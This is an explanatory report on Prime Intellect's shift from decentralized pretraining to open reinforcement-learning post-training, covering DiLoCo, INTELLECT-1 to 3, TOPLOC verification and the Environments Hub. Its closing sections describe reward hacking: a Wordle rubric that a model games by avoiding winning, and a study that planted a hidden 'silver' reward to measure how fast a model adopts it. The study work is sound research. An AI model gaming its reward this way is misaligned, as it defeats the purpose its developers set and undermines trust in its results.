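# Prime Intellect's move from decentralized pretraining to open reinforcement-learning post-training

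## The founding plan and INTELLECT-1: pretraining across three continents

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and sells software for training AI models. It launched in April 2024 with a plan to train large open models over the ordinary internet, using machines that belonged to many owners in many countries. Over the next two years its research moved from this pretraining to reinforcement learning, first on volunteers' machines and then on one conventional cluster. Over the same period its business grew into a commercial training platform. By July 2026, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), it had over 6,000 customers and had just raised $130 million. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that specialises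 in AI chips, and puts its July valuation at $1 billion.

### Why training usually happens in one place

A language model consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the first and usually larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

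Pretraining proceeds in many small steps. At each step, the GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which has one number for every parameter, indicating how to change it to improve the model's predictions. When many GPUs share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they must average their gradients before the next step can begin. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024), an explainer from launch week, gives the example of a model with one billion parameters, whose 2-gigabyte gradient takes at least 16 seconds to cross a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The GPUs sit idle during this transfer, which is repeated at every step. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in the same building and connect them with very fast cables, a practice that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*,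 describe as a growing engineering burden even for those who can afford it.

### The Masterplan of April 2024

The founders came from both of the worlds that the company wanted to join. Johannes Hagemann had built distributed training software at the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Vincent Weisser had worked at Molecule, a platform for biopharma intellectual property, and had helped start VitaDAO, a collective that funds science through blockchain tools. In their founding post, Prime Intellect (2024) set out a four-step "Masterplan":

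1. Pool GPUs from many providers on one platform, already running in a test version.
2. Write software that can train a single model across scattered and mismatched hardware.
3. Train open models together, in fields such as language, coding and science.
4. Launch a decentralized protocol for collective ownership of the models, and build towards AGI (artificial general intelligence) that benefits everyone.

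The fourth step borrowed its design from cryptocurrency. Contributors of computing power, code or capital would earn a share in the models and help to govern them, and "programmable licenses" would bring in revenue. In the press release for its $5.5 million seed round, Prime Intellect (2024) promised "on-chain" components, which run on a blockchain, and a partner at the investment firm CoinFund looked forward to "tokenized ownership". CoinFund and Distributed Global, which both specialise in blockchain businesses, led the round. Juan Benet, creator of the Filecoin storage network, and Clem Delangue, head of the open-model platform Hugging Face, also invested.

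Weisser gave two reasons for the plan in an interview with Rowe (2024) for *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*. The first was that academics lacked computing power, the Silicon Valley giants worked behind closed doors, and there was "no middle ground" between them. The second was the scale of computing required. Weisser said Google had been unable to train its Gemini model in one central cluster because "there's not enough compute in one place."

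The Gemini example shows that one building can be too small for a frontier run, but it doesn't show that strangers' machines on public internet connections could take its place, as Weisser needed it to. Google spread the work over data centers it owned, and Prime Intellect's own explainer credited Google's "best-in-class" network for making that possible. In April 2024, nobody had tried using strangers' machines to train a model anywhere near that size.

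### DiLoCo: train alone, then average

Step two of the plan needed a way around the constant exchange of gradients. Methods for training over long distances "used to be very fragile and of dubious utility", as Clark (2024), in *Import AI 380*, put it, though they had lately begun to improve. Prime Intellect chose one from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. A round of DiLoCo runs as follows:

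1. Every site, or "worker", starts with the same copy of the weights, θ. A worker can be a single server or a whole cluster.
2. Worker *i* trains on its own share of the data for H steps, sending nothing to the others, and arrives at its own weights, θᵢ.
3. The worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, θ − θᵢ, is the pseudo-gradient, a record of everything the worker changed in those H steps.
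4. The k workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights. It has momentum, so part of the direction from earlier rounds carries over. The next round begins from the result.

The workers' models diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model differs from the one ordinary training would have produced, and only experiments can show whether it is as good. Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a 150-million-parameter model, with eight workers and 500 steps between exchanges. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 with 1/500 of the communication of ordinary training with an eightfold batch, which used the same amount of computation and reached 15.30. A third run used the same computation for eight times as many ordinary updates in sequence. It reached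 14.72 but took eight times as long.

Prime Intellect's first research paper, *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), repeated the experiment with open code. For models trained from scratch, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, almost the same as the 13.68 from ordinary training. The gap was wider at 1.1 billion parameters. Ordinary training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo with four workers reached 10.76 when they exchanged results every 125 steps and 11.14 when they exchanged every 500. The paper also reports that, over shorter runs, eight workers used their computation less efficiently than ordinary training did, an awkward finding for a company that hoped to link hundreds of sites. The practical trial went well. Four servers in Canada, Finland and two US states worked alone for about 67 minutes at a time and then needed about five minutes to exchange results.

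### The INTELLECT-1 run

INTELLECT-1 was the attempt to do this at ten times the size. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, chose a cautious 100 local steps between exchanges. They also compressed every number in the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8 by sorting the values into 256 buckets and sending only the bucket labels. Each machine still added the values in full precision so that rounding errors would not pile up. Exchanging a hundredth as often cuts communication by a factor of 100, and the compression cuts it by another factor of 4, which together give the 400-fold reduction that the company advertised.

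At 32 bits, the gradient of a ten-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes, which would take more than five minutes to send over a 1-gigabit connection. A local step of INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds, so ordinary training over such a connection would have left the GPUs idle more than nine-tenths of the time. With DiLoCo and compression, each site had 10 gigabytes of changes to share every 38 minutes. The 400-fold saving assumes 32-bit gradients. Compared with the 16-bit gradients the company had assumed in its own April example, the saving is 200-fold.

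Training ran for 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024, and covered one trillion tokens. It began on four servers and grew to as many as 14 at once, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, for a peak of 112 GPUs. The servers were in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty contributors supplied them, including Hugging Face, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and several pseudonymous individuals.

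Much of the engineering dealt with servers joining and leaving during training. Each server sent out a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that sent none for six. A new server downloaded the current model from one of the others while the rest paused, which took 30 to 60 minutes but happened only every few days. Connection speeds varied unpredictably, so a background program kept measuring them and changed the order in which servers passed data around a ring, to keep the slowest link as fast as possible. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, however, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

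In its launch post, *INTELLECT–1*, Prime Intellect said it was "inviting anyone to contribute compute", but taking part was expensive. The instructions in the company's *Rent & Contribute Compute* had contributors rent eight data-center H100s through its platform and deploy a ready-made INTELLECT-1 software image on them. The "Contribute My Own Compute" option was marked "Coming soon", so someone with a gaming PC, or even a small university lab, could take part only by renting a server. The run was decentralized in geography and in who paid for it, but it was not permissionless, since it did not accept work from unknown hardware. It therefore did not address the problem of checking such work.

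### How good the model was, and how efficient the method

The table gives base-model scores from the technical report, as percentages. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects (random guessing scores 25), HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions.

| Base model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
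|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scores between Meta's two first-generation LLaMA models on exam and science questions. On HellaSwag, it scores below both of them and the smaller MPT-7B. All four comparison models date from 2023. Post-training, in which the company Arcee AI took part, raised the MMLU score to 49.9 and the score on grade-school math problems from 8.1 to 38.6. Part of that gain came from Meta's far larger Llama 3.1 405B, whose output probabilities the team used as training data. The final model was respectable for its budget but well behind the open models of its own year,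 as Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged.

Before the run, Prime Intellect had advertised 98 percent "compute utilization" and exchanges that took less than a minute. The measured figures were 96 percent within the United States, 86 percent across the Atlantic and 83 percent worldwide, with median exchange times of 103, 382 and 469 seconds. Those are still good results for the public internet. But utilization here means only the share of time that a server spends computing instead of communicating, so 38 minutes of computing followed by an exchange of nearly 8 minutes comes to 83 percent. It doesn't measure how much the model learns from each update, which can be less than in ordinary training.

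Measuring that second kind of loss would have required training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, and the team published no such run. The report's claim of "comparable performance" is therefore based on the table above, where the models differ in size and training data as well as in method. The only controlled comparisons were the OpenDiLoCo experiments, which used models at most a ninth of the size, and in those the penalty grew with scale.

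*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, cites later experiments in which going from one DiLoCo worker to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, an assumption Epoch AI calls naive, it would be about 1.7 for INTELLECT-1's 14 servers and 6 for a network of 10,000. Epoch AI also judged from benchmark scores that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time. This indirect evidence suggests that the method wasted only a modest part of the computation.

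### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes 6 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, per parameter per token. For INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released four months earlier, and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2, so these frontier runs were about 500 to 600 times larger. INTELLECT-1 also used far fewer GPUs. It peaked at 112 H100s, while *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, gives 16,000 for Llama 3.

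The gap has since widened. The largest run with a known figure, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, more than 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Developers no longer publish such numbers for most of their leading models, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training computation at fivefold a year. At that rate, a typical frontier run in mid-2026, two years after Llama 3.1, would take near 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 16,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1.

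Epoch AI found that the technical obstacles to training over the internet catching up with the frontier were smaller than one might expect. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques to save bandwidth. Compressing the changes to 4 bits and sending only the most important quarter of them would, in theory, allow a model eight times larger and a run with about 64 times the computation. Sending data while the GPUs keep working would add another factor of four. Decentralized runs had also been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than frontier runs.

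The harder problem is getting enough machines. Jaghouar and colleagues had pointed to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and argued that pooled AI training could one day exceed any central facility. Epoch AI used the same comparison but was less optimistic. It estimated that a network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could manage about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train an older generation of frontier model. Infrastructure worth as much as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These two cases leave room for existing networks to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but Epoch AI concluded that they would still not reach the frontier this decade.

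Bitcoin pays its participants, whereas Folding@home relies on goodwill, as INTELLECT-1 did. INTELLECT-1's contributors were sponsors, and the ownership protocol that was supposed to reward them did not yet exist. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* listed "new economic incentives" among the things still to build and named "frontier model sizes" as the next step. The next model in the series was three times larger, but Prime Intellect did not pretrain it. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the company instead trained an existing model with reinforcement learning, which needs much less frequent communication between machines.

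## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning as a better fit for scattered computers

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, an open "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by RL, on problems whose answers software can check. The next day, Prime Intellect gave its first reason for turning to RL. Its *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025) argued that this kind of training suits scattered machines better than pretraining does.

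### Why rollouts suit slow connections

In RL, unlike in pretraining, the model spends a long time before each update generating a large batch of rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. Machines that generate rollouts don't need to exchange data with one another. Each needs a fairly recent copy of the weights and sends back text and scores, which are much smaller than a gradient. Generation also needs less memory than training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that one Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run all 671 billion parameters of R1.

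The company drew its example from INTELLECT-MATH, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model that it released with the post. The team first fine-tuned an existing Chinese model on 733,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba. It then applied PRIME-RL, an algorithm from Tsinghua University and UIUC that is distinct from the company's own later software of almost the same name. At each step the model wrote four answers to each of 256 questions, 1,024 in all, which took more than ten minutes. Because of the fine-tuning, the model matched a leading model of its size after 47 RL steps instead of 592.

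A ten-minute step leaves time to move a model across the internet. At 2 bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in just under two minutes. RL already has such gaps between exchanges, which INTELLECT-1 needed DiLoCo to create. Prime Intellect concluded that there was "no inherent disadvantage to a distributed training setup". It said that volunteers could train frontier reasoning models, given enough data, donated GPUs and know-how.

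The example does not support a claim that broad. The ten minutes depended on how many GPUs were generating answers. With ten times as many, the same batch would take about a minute, which is less time than it takes to send out the weights. The company's remedy was to generate more rollouts per update, so that generation again takes longer than sending the weights, but the post includes no evidence that a model learns proportionally more from the larger batch.

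The argument also covers only the rollouts. Computing the updates still takes GPUs with plenty of memory and fast links. When Prime Intellect measured the split in INTELLECT-2, rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updates, so nearly a fifth of the work stayed with the well-connected machines. A bigger swarm of volunteers would therefore need a bigger cluster at its center. Some descriptions of RL make the updates' share seem smaller. Kryś and colleagues write that RL can involve 1,000 forward passes (runs of the model to produce output) for every backward pass (the calculation of a gradient), against one for one in pretraining. But a forward pass that writes a single token takes far less computation than a backward pass over a whole answer. Epoch AI notes that generating rollouts takes more GPU time than the backward pass mainly because memory speed limits it, not because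 it involves more arithmetic.

### One training step of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 put the argument into practice between April and May 2025. The model had 32 billion parameters and started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already post-trained with RL. For the run, the company wrote prime-rl, an open-source framework that splits RL into separate programs for generating rollouts and for training, which exchange only data and model files. The RL tools it wanted to replace ran the two jobs in turn within one process. The training set held 259,000 math problems and 26,000 coding problems, all of which software could grade. According to the *INTELLECT-2* technical report, a step ran as follows:

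1. A volunteer's machine asks a central counter which training step still lacks rollouts. A formula that combines the machine's address, the step number and its earlier submissions picks the problems, so that nobody can choose easy ones.
2. The machine writes 16 answers to each problem and scores them. As it writes, it stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens.
3. A trusted validator checks the work with a method called TOPLOC. It passes good files on and expels the sender of a bad one.
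4. The training cluster collects 4,096 answers to 256 problems and updates the weights with GRPO, DeepSeek's RL algorithm. GRPO compares the answers to the same problem with one another and makes the better ones likelier.
5. A program called SHARDCAST cuts the new weights into pieces and sends them through relay servers to the volunteers, whose machines reassemble the file and confirm that it is intact.

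TOPLOC works because checking an answer is much faster than writing one. A model has to write one token at a time, but a validator can run the finished text through the model all at once, recompute the internal states and compare them with the volunteer's fingerprints. This takes as little as a hundredth of the time. The comparison allows for the small numerical differences between types of GPU but still detects when a volunteer has swapped in a different or more heavily compressed model.

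Fingerprints alone would not prevent every form of cheating. A volunteer could save money by cutting answers short, so the validator rejected any answer that ended where the model gave stopping a probability of 10 percent or less. Another volunteer might generate the text with a small model and use the large one only to produce the fingerprints. The large model would then assign low probabilities to many of the tokens, and the validator checked for that pattern. This check was statistical, so a patient cheat might have evaded it. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) later acknowledged that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in how a machine chose its tokens, and introduced a second version to address them.

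The scores had two parts. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the program then subtracted a penalty for missing the length that the prompt had asked for:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

An answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short thus lost 0.3 points. The main purpose of this penalty was to let users set how long the model should think. The *INTELLECT-2* launch post also described a plan to assign short answers to weak machines and long ones to strong machines, so that all would finish at about the same time. If every answer to a problem earned the same reward, GRPO had no difference to learn from, so the system discarded the problem and requested more rollouts, which made more work for volunteers.

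### Hiding the broadcast

The *INTELLECT-2* report says the 32-billion-parameter model's weights took up 62 gigabytes and an average broadcast took 14 minutes, or about 590 megabits per second. INTELLECT-1's sites had exchanged 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes. INTELLECT-2 sent each worker six times as much data, and more often, so the move to RL did not reduce the traffic, but it removed the need to wait for transfers to finish.

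Asynchronous RL lets volunteers generate rollouts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the cluster trains the newest one. INTELLECT-2 used copies two steps old. A model may learn less from attempts it would no longer make, so the team tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts from copies up to four steps old. Its rewards rose along the same curve as in ordinary, synchronous training. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the same holds for larger models, since the test model was a twentieth of the size of INTELLECT-2 and had a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,000 for INTELLECT-2.

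The team ran two main experiments within two weeks, one with short answers and one with long ones. The times are average or approximate, in minutes.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested length (tokens) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Sending the weights to all workers | 14 | 14 |
| Then collecting a full batch of checked rollouts | 22 | 29 |
| One training step on the cluster | 22 | 21 |

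With long answers, sending the weights and collecting a batch took a total of 43 minutes, almost exactly as long as two training steps. A two-step delay was therefore just enough to keep the cluster busy. According to the report, there was very little idle time, which supports the January argument on this point.

The approach worked less well for people with ordinary home connections. According to the *INTELLECT-2* launch post, a machine with four RTX 3090s, a gaming card from 2020, was enough to take part. Their combined memory can hold the model, but at 100 megabits per second each new version would take 83 minutes to download, while the cluster completed nearly four more steps. The relay servers kept only the last five versions, and the system usually discarded rollouts from outdated ones, so volunteers with suitable cards still needed an unusually fast connection.

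### What stayed in the center

Volunteers supplied most of the computation, but they had no control over the run. Prime Intellect's training cluster made every change to the weights. The company's validators accepted or rejected rollouts, its relay servers distributed each new model, and a central "orchestrator" invited machines into the pool and assigned their work. The invitations were automatic, so the run was permissionless in the sense that anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking. The *INTELLECT-2* report describes the orchestrator as a potential single point of failure and says the company planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer network. The company used relays because volunteers who passed weights directly to one another would have revealed their internet addresses to possible attackers.

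The decentralized part of the administration was the ledger of a trial version, or "testnet", of the Prime Intellect protocol. It recorded who owned the training run, which machines had registered and what each had contributed. Participants signed their entries with cryptographic keys, and each upload of rollouts created a ledger event that prompted the validators to start work. The collective ownership promised in the Masterplan would have needed such a record, but the ledger gave contributors no say over the model.

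Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run, but they seem to have come from few contributors. The report's acknowledgements list 18, compared with 30 for INTELLECT-1, even though contributors no longer needed approval to join. One of the 18, "@jackminong", is evidently the report's co-author Jack Min Ong.

### A small gain on a model that was already good

The company tested INTELLECT-2 against the model it was trained from on five benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

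| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

These changes are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. Even the direction is uncertain, because Kryś and colleagues cite an independent evaluation by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They add that nobody can tell whether this was caused by the decentralized setup or by a weakness common to RL post-training. As with INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect published no matching single-cluster run that could help distinguish between these explanations.

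The finished model did not keep to the length it was given either, although length control was meant to set it apart. The length penalties shrank during training, but much more slowly than in the team's trials with smaller models. Training was also unstable. In the team's preliminary runs, a measure of randomness in the model's choices fell, then rose after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. QwQ-32B was less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained weights, perhaps because it had already been through RL once.

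None of these troubles came from slow connections or dishonest volunteers. For larger gains, the *INTELLECT-2* report recommends better starting models, better data and better environments, which are packages of tasks and scoring rules for RL. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) announced that "globally distributed RL works". That is a fair description of the infrastructure, but the run gave very little evidence that the method produces a better model. More volunteers would not have fixed what the company saw as the main constraint.

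### The challenge to AI policy

While the run was under way, Clark argued in *Import AI 409* that if models like INTELLECT-2 proved good and made money, "loose federations of organizations" could pool their machines and become a new kind of competitor. This would weaken an assumption behind much AI policy, that only a few organizations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems, which gives governments a short list of companies to watch. Clark also forecast a distributed training run for a model of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025.

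The forecast was sound. By June, the headline of *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) mentioned a distributed run of 100 billion parameters, and in December Epoch AI found a 72-billion-parameter pretraining run under way on a network called Templar. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes Templar as permissionless and built on the Bittensor blockchain, with a sister platform for decentralized RL. So others continued the decentralized pretraining that Prime Intellect had started with.

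Parameter count is a poor guide to the threat, however, because decentralized runs still use far less total computation than frontier runs. According to Epoch AI, the practical consequence is that rules governments enforce through large data centers will not cover models small enough for a volunteer network to train. How much that matters depends on how dangerous such models become.

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for training on a community's machines with no central coordinator. Large companies have reason to spread training across sites because few places can supply enough electricity for a very large cluster, and doing so will probably strengthen their lead. Fully decentralized training would be harder to govern because nobody could switch it off. No project had reached that stage. INTELLECT-2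 was some way from it because one company in San Francisco coordinated the run, and a government that wanted to stop it would have needed to contact only that company.

INTELLECT-2 also depended on the concentration that Clark thought it might undermine. Alibaba had paid for the pretraining and a first round of RL, and the volunteers slightly adjusted the resulting model. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to spread more easily than pretraining, so they expect strong capabilities to reach more people. But they also think the biggest holders of chips will keep their advantage, and that export controls on chips remain useful.

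The shift from pretraining to inference (running a model to produce output) complicates policy even when no volunteers are involved. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that using ten times as much computation to answer improves a model's performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining (10 to the power of 0.7). A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, could then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each answer. Companies can spread that work over many sites far more easily than they can spread pretraining. Forethought is less sure about the effect of using more inference during training, as INTELLECT-2 did.

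*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a later paper on enforcement, calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile" and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect such training within a decade. That warning depends on distributed methods continuing to scale. It applies more strongly to a company that splits a run between cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold than to volunteers working on a public project with a live map of its contributors.

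### SYNTHETIC-2 and the end of the open runs

A project can use scattered machines only to generate text, the part of the work that seems to suit them best. Prime Intellect had tried this in February 2025 with SYNTHETIC-1, a set of two million worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the coding problems in that set went into INTELLECT-2. The company did this again on a larger scale in June with SYNTHETIC-2, which had "no waitlist, no permission required". Contributors could use their own hardware or rent it through the platform.

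The main model, an updated R1, was too big for most of their machines, so the software grouped machines by speed and location and gave each machine a consecutive block of the model's layers. Each machine ran its block and passed the result to the next, and the last one produced a token and sent it back to the first. If a result failed verification, TOPLOC's second version replayed the chain block by block to find the machine at fault.

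In three days, 1,253 GPUs joined and produced four million solutions, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). At least 736 of them, or 59 percent, were H100s and H200s in eight-GPU data-center servers, so home computers contributed only a minor part of the computing power. TOPLOC penalized machines 37 times, and the company counts all 37 as false alarms. The system therefore very rarely penalized honest contributors, but it caught no cheats, so its ability to stop them remained untested in practice.

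SYNTHETIC-2 did not train a model. Prime Intellect presented it as the foundation for "our next distributed RL run", which it said would produce state-of-the-art models, and named INTELLECT-3 as next. INTELLECT-3 appeared in November 2025, but the company trained it in what Epoch AI calls "a centralized setting" instead of the promised distributed run. Prime Intellect's blog index lists no run open to outside computers between SYNTHETIC-2 and June 2026. In the autumn of 2026, the company used its own services to rewrite its coding agent with a swarm of over 2,000 agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the job used 200 billion tokens from the company's inference service and more than 10,000 of its sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code.

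The company also changed how it described its earlier work. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues cited the January post as "Decentralized training in the inference-time-compute paradigm" and a funding announcement as "$15m to build a peer-to-peer AI protocol". In the June 2026 blog index, the first title begins with "Distributed" and the second reads "$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack". A third post's title no longer includes the words "peer-to-peer decentralized", and the post that introduced the protocol and its testnet is not listed.

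## The Environments Hub and INTELLECT-3: open training on one cluster

In August 2025, Prime Intellect gave a second reason for its turn to RL. It now thought that open AI had too few environments, a problem unrelated to slow connections. Its *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public library of environments and placed them "at the center of current AI progress".

RL can train a model only on tasks that an environment can present and score. According to the company, many startups were building environments and selling them exclusively to a few large, closed labs. If good environments stayed expensive and private, open models would fall further behind. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* called this a "critical bottleneck" and reported the company's view that large labs were spending millions on their own environments.

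The launch post has no figures on what labs were paying or how much the shortage was holding back open models. It also names a different barrier for startups, "the infrastructure and cost of training and serving" models at scale. Prime Intellect sold computing power and was preparing to sell hosted training, so it stood to gain from either claim.

The new approach changed what outsiders could contribute. INTELLECT-1 needed contributors who could pay for eight data-center GPUs, whereas anyone who can program and knows a subject well can write an environment. But environments are harder to check than rollouts. TOPLOC, the verification method from INTELLECT-2, could confirm with little computation that a volunteer had run the right model, while no similar test can confirm that an environment teaches what its author intended.

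### Building an environment

Authors build environments for the Hub with verifiers, the company's open-source library. In the podcast episode Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown, who created the library, recommends the word game Wordle as a first example, because a tiny model can learn it in an hour on a couple of GPUs. A simple version could have these parts:

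1. The task data has one row per puzzle. Each row contains a prompt with the rules and, hidden from the model, the answer, for example PLANT.
2. The rollout procedure runs the game. If the model guesses PLATE, the program replies that P, L and A are in the right places, that T belongs elsewhere and that E is not in the word. The game ends when the model finds the word or has made six guesses.
3. The rubric scores the finished game with one or more reward functions and combines their results by weight.

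If the rubric rewards both winning and speed, the formula could be:

reward = 0.8 × solved + 0.2 × (6 − guesses) / 5

Here "solved" is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win in three guesses gets a reward of 0.92, a win in five gets 0.84 and a loss gets 0. Suppose the model plays the same puzzle four times, winning once in three guesses and once in five, and losing twice. The average reward is 0.44, so training makes the choices in the two winning games more likely and those in the losing games less likely.

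A small change to the rubric can ruin the environment. Suppose the author awards 0.1 points for every correctly placed letter in every guess, hoping to encourage progress. A model that guesses PLATE and then solves the puzzle with PLANT scores 0.8 points. A model that guesses PLANE six times scores 2.4 without solving it. With enough training, the model will probably learn to avoid winning. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a gap between what the rubric measures and what its author wanted.

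The finished environment is an ordinary Python package that others can install, copy and modify. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, explains that many RL frameworks keep environments inside the training code, so outsiders have to learn the whole codebase before they can add a task. A separate package can also be used to evaluate models, since evaluation needs the same tasks and scoring. In 2026, Prime Intellect redesigned verifiers to separate the tasks and scoring from the "harness", the program through which the model works, so users can run the same tasks with different coding agents.

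### From 400 environments to 2,500

The Hub grew quickly, partly because the company paid people to contribute. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) counted over 400 environments in October 2025, two months after the launch. The company offered bounties of $100 to $500 for tasks open to anyone, and $1,000 to over $5,000 for harder tasks assigned by application. A residency program for environment builders had drawn over 500 applicants. The Hub passed 500 environments in November 2025, and a year later Prime Intellect advertised "2,500+ community environments" on its homepage.

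These totals are poor evidence of the environments' quality or their usefulness for serious training. As of October 2025, the company had reviewed just over 80 implementations, about a fifth of the Hub, and the 2026 homepage gives only the total number of environments. Brown told Sequoia that the most popular ones tended to be the examples in the documentation, while many of the people the company works with keep their own environments private.

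Anyone who reimplements an established benchmark for one of the larger bounties has to reproduce its known scores for several models. This catches mistakes in the tasks or the grader, but it does not show how a model will behave after hundreds of steps of training against that grader. Brown recommends small training runs to find weaknesses, because a model will often discover a loophole that a human reviewer has missed. Published datasets can also be faulty. When Prime Intellect integrated 23 collections totaling about 365,000 tasks, it uploaded cleaned versions where the originals "needed fixing".

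### How a loophole takes over

In May 2026, the company studied how such loopholes spread. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that planted a loophole on purpose. The researchers asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for short texts that met several checkable rules, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. They also secretly rewarded any text that contained the word "silver":

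total reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The hidden score was 1 if the word appeared and 0 otherwise, and *w* set its weight. The prompt never mentioned silver. The researchers varied the difficulty of the visible task and recorded how many training steps the hidden reward took to reach half its maximum.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps to half the hidden reward |
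|---|---|---|
| Pass every check to score at all | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest check | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model adopted the trick fastest when the real task was impossible or trivial. If every attempt gets the same visible score, RL can only learn from whether an attempt contains "silver", so the whole update reinforces using that word. A moderately difficult task gives the model something else to learn, which slowed the hack but did not prevent it.

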